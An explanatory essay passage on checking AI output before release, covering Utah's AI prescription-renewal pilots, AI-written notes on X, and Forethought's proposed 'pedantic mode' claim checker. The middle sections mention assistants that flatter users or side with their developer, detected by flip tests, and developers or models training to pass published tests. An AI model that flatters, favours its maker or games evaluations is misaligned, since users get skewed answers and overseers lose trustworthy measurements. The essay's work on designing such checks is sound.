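Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the system passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 percent of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent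 review. A physician's disagreement doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed the patient, since two doctors might also disagree with each other.

For another renewal pilot, run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short. A system with four disagreements in 250 would pass the first stage, but that result would show only that its disagreement rate is at most about 3.2 percent, again with 90 percent confidence. A numerical standard is still useful because everyone knows in advance what result would stop the system from moving to the next stage.

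In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic renewal pilot, partly because the state had agreed to it without consulting the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician still approved every renewal and that the system had to prove consistently safe before the next phase. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warns that staged plans like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

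The social network X also uses people as a gate for text written by AI. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes bots that write notes adding context to misleading posts on X. As with notes written by people, a bot's note appears only if many readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful.

### An assistant with a "pedantic mode"

Forethought proposes that AI assistants offer a "pedantic mode", in which no statement is false or misleading, even on an unusual reading. A tool would extract every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources. Forethought wants to use this to score and train models, but the tool could also serve as a release gate.

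The proposal includes tests for what Forethought calls epistemic virtues, such as calibration and freedom from bias and flattery. An assistant is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it gives a 70 percent chance of being true are true. A "flip test" for bias presents a dispute between the assistant's developer and another company twice, with the names swapped the second time. If the assistant sides with its developer both times, it is biased. A similar test for flattery changes which answer the user would like to hear.

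Someone would first have to build a reliable claim extractor and connect it to trusted sources. Forethought suggests starting with a few subjects. The extractor will probably be a weak point, because a gate can't check a claim that the extractor misses, as happened with the empty lists in Gupta's experiment.

Checking every sentence could also be expensive. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would highlight misleading rhetoric, would need five model calls per sentence, or about 3 million tokens for an hour of reading. At December 2025 prices, this would cost at least $1 and perhaps more than $100. Thousands of readers can share the cost of checking a news article, but most answers from an assistant have only one reader.

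Someone also has to choose the criteria and the trusted sources. The airline can use its own policy for refunds, but no such authority exists for many political or medical questions. A developer that sets its own criteria might choose ones its model already meets. Forethought wants the tests to be open. For another of its tools, it suggests that users could choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That would respect their judgement, but it could lead the gate to approve whatever their favourite source claims. The dispute in Utah suggests that experts will want a say before the system goes into use.

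Publishing tests makes them easier to inspect but also easier to train for. Forethought therefore suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time. A developer might keep some checklist items out of training for the same reason.

A gate that blocks too much would deprive readers of useful answers. Suppose a passenger asks about a long delay, and the assistant drafts "You can probably claim compensation." This could be false if bad weather caused the delay, so a strict gate might remove it. The passenger might then never file a valid claim. Adding every exception would make the sentence safer but harder to use. Forethought's criteria conflict here, since its clarity test penalises hedging that hides what the assistant thinks.

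Readers usually don't know when a gate has removed a true sentence, so they can't complain about it as they could about a false one. A developer would have to measure how often this happens by running sentences known to be correct through the gate. The assistant could also keep an uncertain sentence and label it "not confirmed". Readers could then decide whether to look further, although some would ignore the label.
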